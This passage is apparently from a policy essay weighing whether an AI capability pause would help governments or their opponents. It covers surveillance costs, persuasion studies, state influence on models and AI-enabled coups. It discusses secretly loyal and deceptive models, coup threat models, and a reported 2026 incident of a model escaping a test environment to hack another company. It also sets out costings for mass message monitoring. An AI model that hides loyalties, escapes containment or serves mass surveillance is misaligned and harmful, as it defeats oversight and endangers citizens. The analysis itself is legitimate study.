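A police force that already has good software can improve its surveillance by buying more cameras. Running the software on them takes surprisingly little hardware. Suppose a program checks one frame a second from each of Pudong's 290,000 cameras for people and vehicles, at 10¹⁰ operations per frame. The daily total is

290,000 × 86,400 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations

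which about thirty H100s could perform at a tenth of their top speed. The MIRI draft would allow this in a monitored facility.

More cameras also produce more data for training better narrow systems. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese facial-recognition companies developed about ten more software products, or 49 percent more, in the two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. The increase included commercial software, and the companies became three times as likely to export. The researchers think one reason is access to police data, which would mean that governments help improve surveillance software by buying it.

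Post-training can extend existing models to languages they now handle poorly. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial models aren't good enough at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor their speakers effectively, because the market is too small to justify the expense. The Chinese government is therefore paying for models that are good enough. Post-training a 100-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of Tibetan would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the level at which the MIRI draft treaty requires approval. A shortage of Tibetan text would probably be a bigger obstacle than the treaty.

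The largest improvements may come from connecting systems the police already have. Ryan and colleagues consider analyzing data and sharing it between departments at least as hard as collecting it. A camera that recognizes a fugitive is useless if the alert reaches the nearest patrol the next morning. In 2020 a Ministry of Public Security newspaper reported that officers in Hangzhou had arrested a man 17 minutes after a system matched him to a known fugitive. In Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, a 2023 contract called for software that would detect crowds in real time and raise alarms, which it could pass up to the City Brain. Programmers can build such connections without a stronger model, and current models can help write the code.

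### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Until recently, governments that could intercept everyone's messages had no way to read them all. Suppose 100 million people each write 2,000 words a day. At 1.35 tokens per word, that comes to

100,000,000 × 2,000 × 1.35 = 270 billion tokens

At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read everything for $27,000 a day. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano in August 2025 at $0.05 per million input tokens, which would cut the cost to $13,500 a day, or about $5 million a year. Writing a ten-token label for every thousand tokens read would add about $1,100 a day, at $0.40 per million output tokens.

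A ministry would be unlikely to send intercepted messages to an American company, but it could run a model itself. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations a day. Roughly 500 H100s running at a tenth of their top speed could do this, and they would cost about $16 million at the 2025 price. A 100-billion-parameter model would need about 6,300 chips, costing nearly $200 million. Chips can run faster than this when the model mostly reads text and writes little, so an efficient ministry could use fewer.

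Besides computing, the ministry would have to pay for storage and engineers, and for more computing if it wanted to monitor calls and video. It would also need access to the messages. This is easy if the country's main messaging service hands them over. But if the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company that carries them can't read them, and the ministry would have to break into phones one by one or force companies to weaken their security.

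The model would also raise false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million people are organizing protests, and the model flags 90 percent of them but also 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about a million people, of whom 9,000 would be organizers, so more than 99 percent of the alerts would be wrong. If an officer could check 50 alerts a day, the ministry would need about 20,000 officers to check one day's alerts.

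The ministry could try to reduce false alarms by having the 100-billion-parameter model reread the flagged people's messages, which would take only about 60 more chips. If this removed nine tenths of the false alarms and kept all the organizers, about 2,200 officers could check the people still flagged. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, by Weber's figures, and far more informers. At that rate a country of 100 million would need 600,000 officers. The comparison overstates the software's advantage, since the Stasi also recruited informers, followed people and interrogated them, but sorting reports was a large part of its work.

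A pause could also hold the ministry back by leaving it with more false alarms. Models that better understand jokes, slang and veiled references would waste less of the officers' time, and post-training might provide only some of that improvement. Ryan and colleagues looked at more than 100 Chinese job postings for censors and concluded that companies still need people for cultural and political judgment. How much this limitation protects anyone depends on what the government wants. A prosecutor who needs evidence for an independent court can't do much with an alert that is probably wrong, but a ruler who wants people to be afraid may not mind questioning some who have done nothing.

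Using AI to read text at low cost helps the ministry's opponents much less, because they don't have the messages. They could search leaked documents or published contracts, which might occasionally expose something important. Their best protection against the ministry's system is encryption, which they already have and would keep during a capability pause.

### Effects on unrest and repression

*AI-tocracy* is the strongest study of whether police AI works. Beraja and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with police contracts for facial-recognition AI. They found that when unrest rose in a prefecture (an area the size of a large city and its surroundings), police there bought more of the technology in the next quarter. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, was followed by a rise in purchases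 of about 0.2 standard deviations.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because places that expect trouble buy more AI. The researchers therefore used the weather. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local rain, thunder and wind affect whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture, and the police can't control any of them. The researchers then estimated

unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI) + other factors

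where "weather" is the unrest that the weather would predict and "AI" is what the local police had bought by the previous quarter. They found a to be about 0.92 and c about −0.23. One standard deviation more AI therefore reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by 0.23 ÷ 0.92, or a quarter. Where the police had bought high-resolution cameras as well, the reduction was roughly half. Cameras without the AI had no clear effect.

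AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies bought had no clear effect either. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because well-run cities had both more technology and fewer protests. Still, nobody assigned AI to cities at random, and the estimate of c is imprecise, missing the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the analysis. The researchers don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

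In a study of the Golden Shield Project, Xu examines how governments use better information. A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from people with mild complaints has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance by paying for welfare. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the ruler can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else, which would also leave people who never protest worse off.

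Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that got the system early with those that got it later. The first phase, complete by 2005 in about 40 prefectures, consisted mainly of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. The second added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Surveillance increased arrests of political activists and spending on police and courts, while spending on welfare and other public goods fell. The measures are imperfect because police spending also covers ordinary crime and the list of 4,531 political detentions must be incomplete. But past arrests did not predict which counties the government chose as pilots, so it probably did not simply put cameras where repression was already worst.

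Much of this surveillance predates modern face matching. If databases and ticket checks alone helped officials find and arrest activists, even a cap thousands of times lower than 10²⁴ FLOP would have left those tools in place.

Information doesn't stop a protest unless someone acts on it. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on how Chinese cities make sure that someone does. The cities employ grid workers to monitor households and mediate disputes, but these workers often neglect tedious or risky tasks. Many now have to carry phones that track their location and to upload live photographs proving they are on patrol. Using 51,611 procurement contracts, Zhang and colleagues found that protests declined significantly in cities that introduced this monitoring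 of workers, which requires only ordinary phones and software. Quiet noncooperation has long limited what governments could do with their surveillance, and the monitoring makes it harder, though it can't force an officer to obey an order to shoot.

All these studies compare places that had more police technology with places that had less, in a country where people had access to much the same phones and apps. They are good evidence that more surveillance helps the police. They don't show whether the government or its opponents gained more overall from the technology of those years, because the opponents' gains were similar everywhere and a comparison between places can't measure them. They also don't measure the effect of language models, which the police hardly used before 2023.

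Some newer work suggests that the effects wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) uses two surveillance pilots in China that coincided with national surveys. New surveillance made people considerably more compliant, but the effect shrank as they got used to it and reassessed the risk of disobeying. If unrest follows the same pattern, a government that stopped expanding its surveillance system would gradually lose some of the benefit. A cap on training wouldn't prevent it from expanding the system, though each expansion might frighten people less than the last.

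*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that Chinese people still protest over land seizures, unpaid wages, pollution and local corruption, and that the system depends on neighborhood committees, local officials and police stations. The number and loyalty of the people in these roles may limit what existing AI can do more than the quality of the models does.

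Digital surveillance seems to provoke less resistance than human informers. Xu (2022) found that both deter political participation, but people find digital surveillance less intrusive, so governments can expand it quickly. It may also reduce crime. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that crime fell more steeply between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks. To separate cause from effect, the study used the presence of local camera makers, which leads cities to install more cameras. A government that can point to safer streets can more easily keep its cameras, and a pause would give it no reason to remove them.

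### Surveillance outside China

Companies in many countries sell surveillance AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, counted 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. China's sales tilted toward autocracies and weak democracies, unlike its sales of other advanced technology or American sales of surveillance AI. But such countries in the sample made only about a quarter of their deals with China, an average of 2.2 out of 8.5. If China stopped exporting, most of them would have other suppliers.

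These governments also bought more from China in years of unrest, and the quality of their elections tended to decline at the same time. The timing suggests they wanted the technology for political control. It is much weaker evidence that the technology caused the decline, because a ruler who is already cracking down would both buy cameras and harass the opposition. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no such decline.

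Price is less of an obstacle to buying surveillance AI than one might expect. The median value was $22.5 million among the few Chinese deals with a known value. Weber reports that free trials, subsidies and state loans have helped Chinese surveillance AI reach more than eighty countries, and that Ecuador paid for its system partly in oil. Sellers often train the buyers. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped officials get into the phones of opposition politicians after the officials had failed on their own. All of this trade could continue during a pause.

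Democracies use the same technology. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than 3 million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, which led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts, or about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. The rate is low partly because the police compare passers-by with a short list of wanted people rather than with millions of identity photographs. During the 2024 Olympics, the authorities in Paris used AI to monitor the density and movement of crowds but not to identify faces. Much of the difference between these systems and China's is due to legal limits on facial recognition rather than a lack of computing power. A government that changed the law during a pause could extend these systems without training a large model.

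Weber notes that some governments have built vast surveillance systems but use the data haphazardly, to pursue people they are already interested in. These governments may have the most to gain from existing AI. A ministry that had recorded phone calls for years without enough staff to listen to them could use open-weight models to transcribe and search them all. It could then look for calls that its current opponents made long before they had any reason to expect automated monitoring.

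## Political persuasion with AI that a pause would permit

A cap on training would limit how well governments can use AI to persuade their citizens if AI's persuasiveness comes mainly from larger training runs. It would do much less if that persuasiveness comes from well-chosen instructions, access to an audience and post-training that needs little compute.

### Scale against post-training

In the largest test so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference in final rating between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

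To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open-weight models of different sizes the same post-training. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.8 points. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the gain was 1.6 points, so a model trained with a hundred times the compute of the largest would gain only about 3.2 points over it. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. The more persuasive one beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which probably used about 6 and 12 times as much compute.

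Fairly simple post-training made a small model much more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote at least twelve replies at each turn, and the second model chose which one to send. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 8B is below the cap in both the MIRI draft and Miotti's treaty.

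The model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which is far above the cap. Under Miotti's treaty, a government would have to build a substitute from a smaller model, which might work less well. The MIRI draft would allow the post-training without approval, because passing 56,283 conversations of 2,000 tokens each through a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1 percent of the draft's limit.

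Telling a model to use facts and evidence also raised its persuasive effect, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a government with a file on every citizen would gain little persuasive power by giving those files to a chatbot.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A ministry that controls the press may not care about these errors, but an opposition newspaper with a reputation to protect would have to check what its chatbot said.

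### Voters, debaters and newer models

In a companion paper in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the top two candidates, and these conversations moved people more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, much as in the British experiments, where 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

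Results from newer models are some evidence that general capability matters more than the British experiments suggest. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. The first models they tested raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertisements, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change to recent gains in general capability.

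That explanation is plausible, but the newer models also had different post-training, and the experiments didn't vary training compute separately. Changing the instructions alone could also change the result. GPT-5 moved people by 20 points when simply told to persuade them and by 11 when told to rely on information. The same information prompt made Claude more persuasive, so a campaign would have to test instructions on each model it used.

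Existing AI can beat elite human persuaders in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much it can say, which a cap on training would not limit.

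However, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who wanted to keep opinions changed would probably have to keep talking to people, which is easier through a channel those people use every day.

Political movements also need people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with AI made people 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This could help an opposition mobilize sympathizers who do not currently act. The experiments did not test whether AI could persuade sympathizers to remain inactive,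 which would be more useful to a government.

### Persuasion outside paid conversations

People in these experiments were paid to discuss politics, but in ordinary life they mostly ask chatbots about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

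Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the open conversation shifted 21 percent of people and the hidden campaign about 1 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40 percent of its users, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics. Even among people who heard its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is apparently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also noticed the slant and were less willing to keep using the chatbot.

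A government that licensed every chatbot in the country would have less reason to worry about users leaving, because the alternatives would have the same slant. But it still couldn't make users ask about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. Their study tested only changes to a chatbot's instructions, on one issue, so a company or state that also used post-training might achieve more.

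### How states influence what models say

Governments can influence AI without running a persuasion campaign, because language models learn from text that governments publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with such news. The share reached 24 percent among documents that mentioned particular leaders and institutions.

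The researchers then trained an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted news articles, it gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. If each article had 1,000 tokens, this took about

6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (6.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Sixteen H100 chips at 40 percent of their top speed could do that in less than two minutes, so no cap on compute would stop a government from slanting a model it can post-train.

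The pattern extends beyond China. In a comparison of 37 countries whose main language few foreigners speak, commercial models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favorably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, but Waight and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. State media coordinate their messages and often publish them for free, while independent newspapers put articles behind paywalls. The problem may be worst in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

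A pause could preserve some of this slant. Developers can filter state propaganda out of training data, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing so with Russian material. Removing its influence from a finished model is harder, and under a cap, anyone who retrained from scratch on cleaner text would have to build a smaller model than today's best. But continued development wouldn't necessarily correct the slant. In Waight and colleagues' tests, the larger models favored the Chinese government more when answering in Chinese, and newer models showed the same general pattern.

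China also regulates models directly. Its 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and require companies to pass a security assessment before offering services that could influence public opinion. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 AI services had completed the required registration by November 2025.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the other five refused less than 3 percent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu caution that they did not establish that China's AI rules caused the refusals. Still, the gap between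 the Chinese models and the others was much smaller on less sensitive questions, and the Chinese model that refused least was released before the rules took effect.

Censorship can also be hard to notice. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright but often softened or replaced content, particularly when a question mentioned the government or used language that might mobilize people. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

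### Open models and control of channels

Opposition groups can use the same open-weight models as the government. Downloading a Chinese model doesn't remove its censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's restrictions persist across languages and pass to models distilled from it. But an opposition group can choose another model or modify R1. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions on censored subjects. The methods that made Llama 3.1 8B more persuasive would also work for a small party with a few good engineers. A pause would leave the two sides fairly close in the quality of their arguments.

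They would differ more in how many people they could reach. The average change in opinion is roughly

average change = share of people reached × change per person reached

Suppose a ministry reaches 60 percent of the population through television, schools and the only permitted chatbot, and shifts the opinion of each person it reaches by 2 points. The average change across the whole population is 1.2 points. An opposition group with a much better chatbot shifts people by 12 points but reaches only 2 percent of them, for an average of 0.24. A stronger model that doubled the effect on each person would raise that average to only 0.48. With its existing chatbot, the group could match the ministry by reaching 10 percent of the population.

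Governments have many ways to prevent that. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and a state can also order app stores to remove a chatbot or require users of messaging services to prove their identity. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these identity checks to limit how many people persuasive AI can reach. The checks would limit an anonymous opposition campaign more than a ministry that can approve its own accounts. Where opponents can advertise freely and voters can choose among chatbots, the government has a much smaller advantage, and the companies that decide what their models will argue for may have more influence than the government.

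For persuasion, then, the third step of the claim holds mainly in countries where the government already controls what people read and hear. AI may make that control more effective, but much of the government's advantage would exist without AI.

### What a cap would remove

The MIRI draft would preserve nearly all of today's persuasive capability, because existing models would stay in use and governments could keep post-training them. This is close to certain as long as inspectors don't restrict what people use the models for.

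Miotti's ban on possessing large models would remove more. GPT-4o probably took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. On the trend from the 2025 experiments, a model at the cap of 10²⁴ would be less persuasive by about

1.59 × log₁₀(38) ≈ 2.5 points

The better version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, so a model at the cap would be roughly four fifths as persuasive. The post-trained Llama model had an effect of 9 points, which suggests a similar loss. This estimate is much less certain because it relies on British participants writing in English, and small models may argue less well in other languages.

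The persuasive capabilities a pause would prevent are harder to predict. The trend comes from short conversations with models available by May 2025 and may not hold for AI agents that can choose whom to approach, start conversations and return to the same person for months. Governments with their own channels could probably use such agents most effectively, and in that case a pause would protect their opponents.

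## Whether stronger AI would help rulers or their opponents

The case against a pause depends most on its fourth step, the claim that the AI a pause prevented would have evened the balance of power between governments and their opponents. Nobody can measure the effects of models that don't exist, so both sides argue from what has limited rulers in the past, mainly their need for other people to carry out orders.

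### Why rulers have needed people

A president who wants an opposition leader in prison needs a prosecutor to bring charges, officers to make the arrest, guards to lock the cell and taxpayers to pay them. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn the target. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of October 1973, when Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but the departures helped turn Congress against Nixon.

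The more people an order involves, the harder it is to keep secret. If each of n people has an independent chance p of leaking it, then

chance that nobody leaks = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a ruler depends on 200 people and each has a 1 percent chance of defecting, the chance that none of them defects is 13 percent. With ten people it is 90 percent. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that people decide independently, and real people influence one another. But they explain why a ruler would like to depend on fewer people.

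This dependence has also affected how governments treat everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A government that harms its people too badly also harms the families of its police and soldiers, and those police and soldiers can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does.

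The best evidence for the argument about taxpayers comes from states that depend on oil revenue. They need less from their citizens, and many have been less accountable to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens may help keep autocrats in power more than it helps bring down democracies.

As Davidson explained in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, most soldiers don't want to fight their comrades, so in a coup they join whichever side seems to be winning. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. This helps explain how 60 soldiers could depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and how ten could carry out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Staying in power takes more people. Davidson also described a military government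 in Ghana that had to hand power back because so much of society would not cooperate.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy. Such AI would surpass top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

Stronger AI could help rulers if it is loyal to them. Suppose an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. The robots might then follow an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to obey the commander in chief. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated for this to work, as long as the rest of it didn't intervene.

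Copies of the same model also tend to make the same decision. Among 200 officials given an illegal order, a few will probably have scruples, but 200 copies of a model may all obey. Whoever controlled the model's training would decide whether this helped a ruler. If developers trained the model to refuse illegal orders and report them, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, a ministry that ran on it might be harder to corrupt than one staffed by people.

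Another danger is a hidden loyalty. A chief executive whose research staff consists of AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models would build the same loyalty into later ones, which armies and ministries might eventually buy. Experiments provide some evidence that this is possible. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, though Davidson and colleagues describe such deception as basic and easy to discover. They also cite a test in which auditors who could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. A hidden loyalty might benefit a company executive at the government's expense, so it would not necessarily strengthen whoever is in office.

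The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that once AI does all AI research, there is a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in four months. The people with early access would then be as far ahead of the public as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, its much weaker predecessor. Very few people might have that access, since AI would have replaced the researchers who now need it for their work.

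All three risk factors require AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues were writing. AI has since closed some of that gap. In July 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, an incident that Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours. Davidson and colleagues describe hacking as one route to a coup, but nobody has yet built a robot army for a hacker to take over. The history of coups is good evidence that rulers and plotters depend on other people, but it is still a prediction that AI will end this dependence.

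### Losing influence without a coup

Rulers could also stop needing people without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each step looks sensible: a tax office automates its audits, an army automates its patrols because a rival has done so, and companies replace their staff because competitors have. Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. If their share fell to 10 percent, the government would get most of its revenue from AI companies and would lose little by neglecting everyone else.

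Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones. Police who could predict protests would have less reason to fear them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human work, which makes the importance of that work hard to recognize. The lack of examples also makes their argument hard to test.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A capability pause would make that assumption false, but existing models could still spread through companies and ministries. How far disempowerment went would depend on how many jobs those models could do.

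Stronger AI might instead leave governments too weak. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea of a "narrow corridor" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at cognitive tasks in general. The idea comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. AGI could help a state crush society, but it could also make companies, gangs or other private groups so capable that the state could no longer govern them.

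In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns that bad actors will outmaneuver a government that adopts AI too slowly, but that adopting it too fast risks enabling AI surveillance. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, Hammond expects AI to make slow governments fragment or shrink to a few core functions. There is some evidence that governments are slow. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which inspectors confirmed that firms a model had flagged as fraudulent didn't exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the findings.

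Critics are right that a pause would protect governments from a real threat if private groups would otherwise outpace the state. But weakening a government doesn't necessarily make its people more powerful. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) scores countries on the strength of both state and society. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, its example of an absent state, gets about 3.2 for each, while Colombia gets 5.7 for its state and 6.4 for its society. A language model produced the scores, so they are weak evidence for this point, though they illustrate it. Still, where a state collapses, militias often take over, and they may threaten newspapers at least as much as the police did.

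### Stronger AI in many hands

The argument about coups assumes that a few people control the strongest AI. Davidson and colleagues think that if everyone had it, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep that group in check. They would have several government bodies oversee military AI, and would give hacking tools first to the people who secure important systems. But they want AI that is good at political strategy to be available ideally to the public, or at least to every political party. Hadshar, one of Davidson's two co-authors, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, should have frontier AI.

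Stronger AI could help rulers' opponents in several ways. A local newspaper could use it to trace a minister's shell companies through leaked records in an afternoon instead of a year. Activists could check their phones for spyware and for the flaws that police use to break in. Three people could organize a strike of thousands, using AI for legal questions and translation. A town whose government gives services only to loyal citizens could run its own clinic or school more cheaply. These are reasonable extrapolations from what people do with weaker tools, but the evidence for them is much thinner than the evidence from China that surveillance helps the police.

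Giving everyone the same AI might not be enough to help the opposition, because AI makes it easier to turn money into work. Hadshar points out that people's labor is valuable and that nobody can seize it from them. Even a very rich employer has to find suitable people and persuade them to take part, whereas someone with enough money for computing power could run more copies of an AI.

Suppose a ministry has 50,000 staff. An opposition movement has 500,000 volunteers who each give two hours a week, which is equivalent to 25,000 full-time staff, so the ministry has twice as much labor. Then both gain access to an AI that does a year of one person's work for $10,000. The ministry spends $1 billion on it and the movement spends $5 million. The ratio becomes

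(50,000 + 100,000) ÷ (25,000 + 500) ≈ 5.9

If the price falls to $1,000, the ratio rises to 35. These figures are invented, but opposition movements usually have more people than money, and having more people matters less as AI gets cheaper.

The calculation leaves out tasks in which effort beyond a certain point adds nothing. If a ministry can't break the movement's encryption, assigning more analysts to the intercepted messages won't help, and a newspaper has to prove a theft only once. Stronger AI would help opponents most with tasks like these, and governments most with tasks that depend on volume, such as watching a whole population. The fourth step is therefore more plausible for secrecy and exposure than for the overall balance of power.

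### What open-weight models add

A company that runs a chatbot can record what its users ask, change the answers or close their accounts, and a government can order it to do any of these. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid this. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes if each parameter uses one byte, so it fits on two H100 chips, which together cost roughly $60,000 in 2025. A newspaper or a political party could afford that, and activists with less money could run a smaller model on a laptop.

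Having a model's parameters doesn't guarantee that the model is trustworthy. The auditors who found the hidden objective had access to the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish in full. But developers can't use a later update to give a downloaded copy a new loyalty, and its users can retrain it.

Opponents don't need the newest model if a slightly older one will do. Because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, groups with less money can often match a frontier model one or two years later, even though Davidson and colleagues put the yearly rise in the cost of developing a new one at 2.5-fold. If a training run costs $1 billion today, the same performance would cost about

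$1 billion ÷ 3² ≈ $110 million

in two years. Davidson and colleagues still expect frontier AI to become more concentrated on balance, because the leaders' costs are rising and AI that does research could lengthen their lead.

The effect of a ban on new open-weight models depends on whether closed models keep improving. Suppose open models are a year behind. If closed models improve for another five years, the gap grows to six years. Officials could use the newer models, but their opponents could use them only while the government allowed it. If all training stopped, the gap would stay at one year, and it would close if companies then published the models they already had.

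Publishing the models' parameters would let anyone remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Kokotajlo gives this as the reason Plan A would publish research but not parameters. That may be the right choice if the models could help terrorists make bioweapons, but citizens would then have to rent the tools they were supposed to use to watch the government.

A ban on new open-weight models would also weaken some governments. A small autocracy with no AI industry can now run an open-weight model on its own servers without anyone's permission. After a ban, it would have to keep using old models or buy access to newer ones from a foreign company, which could cut it off. The leading AI states would gain power over that government, but its citizens would benefit only if no company would sell to it.

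### Three places to stop

A pause's effect on liberty would depend on how much human work AI could do at the level where the pause held it.

| Stopping level | Who would have access | Work AI could take over | People a ruler would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | The public, with some delays and restrictions; anyone with hardware, for open-weight models | Sorting, translating, drafting and much programming | Police, soldiers, guards and most workers |
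| AI equal to top experts | Several companies and governments; the public mainly by renting | Nearly all desk work, then manual work as robots spread | Fewer each year |
| Superintelligence | Perhaps one project, or a few people within it | Everything, including weapons research and command | Possibly nobody |

Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stayed at its December 2025 level forever, extreme concentration of power would not be a great worry. Hadshar would still expect moderate concentration, within the historical range. This is an expert's judgment about models that are now a year old, but it fits the history of coups, since those models could not replace soldiers or police officers.

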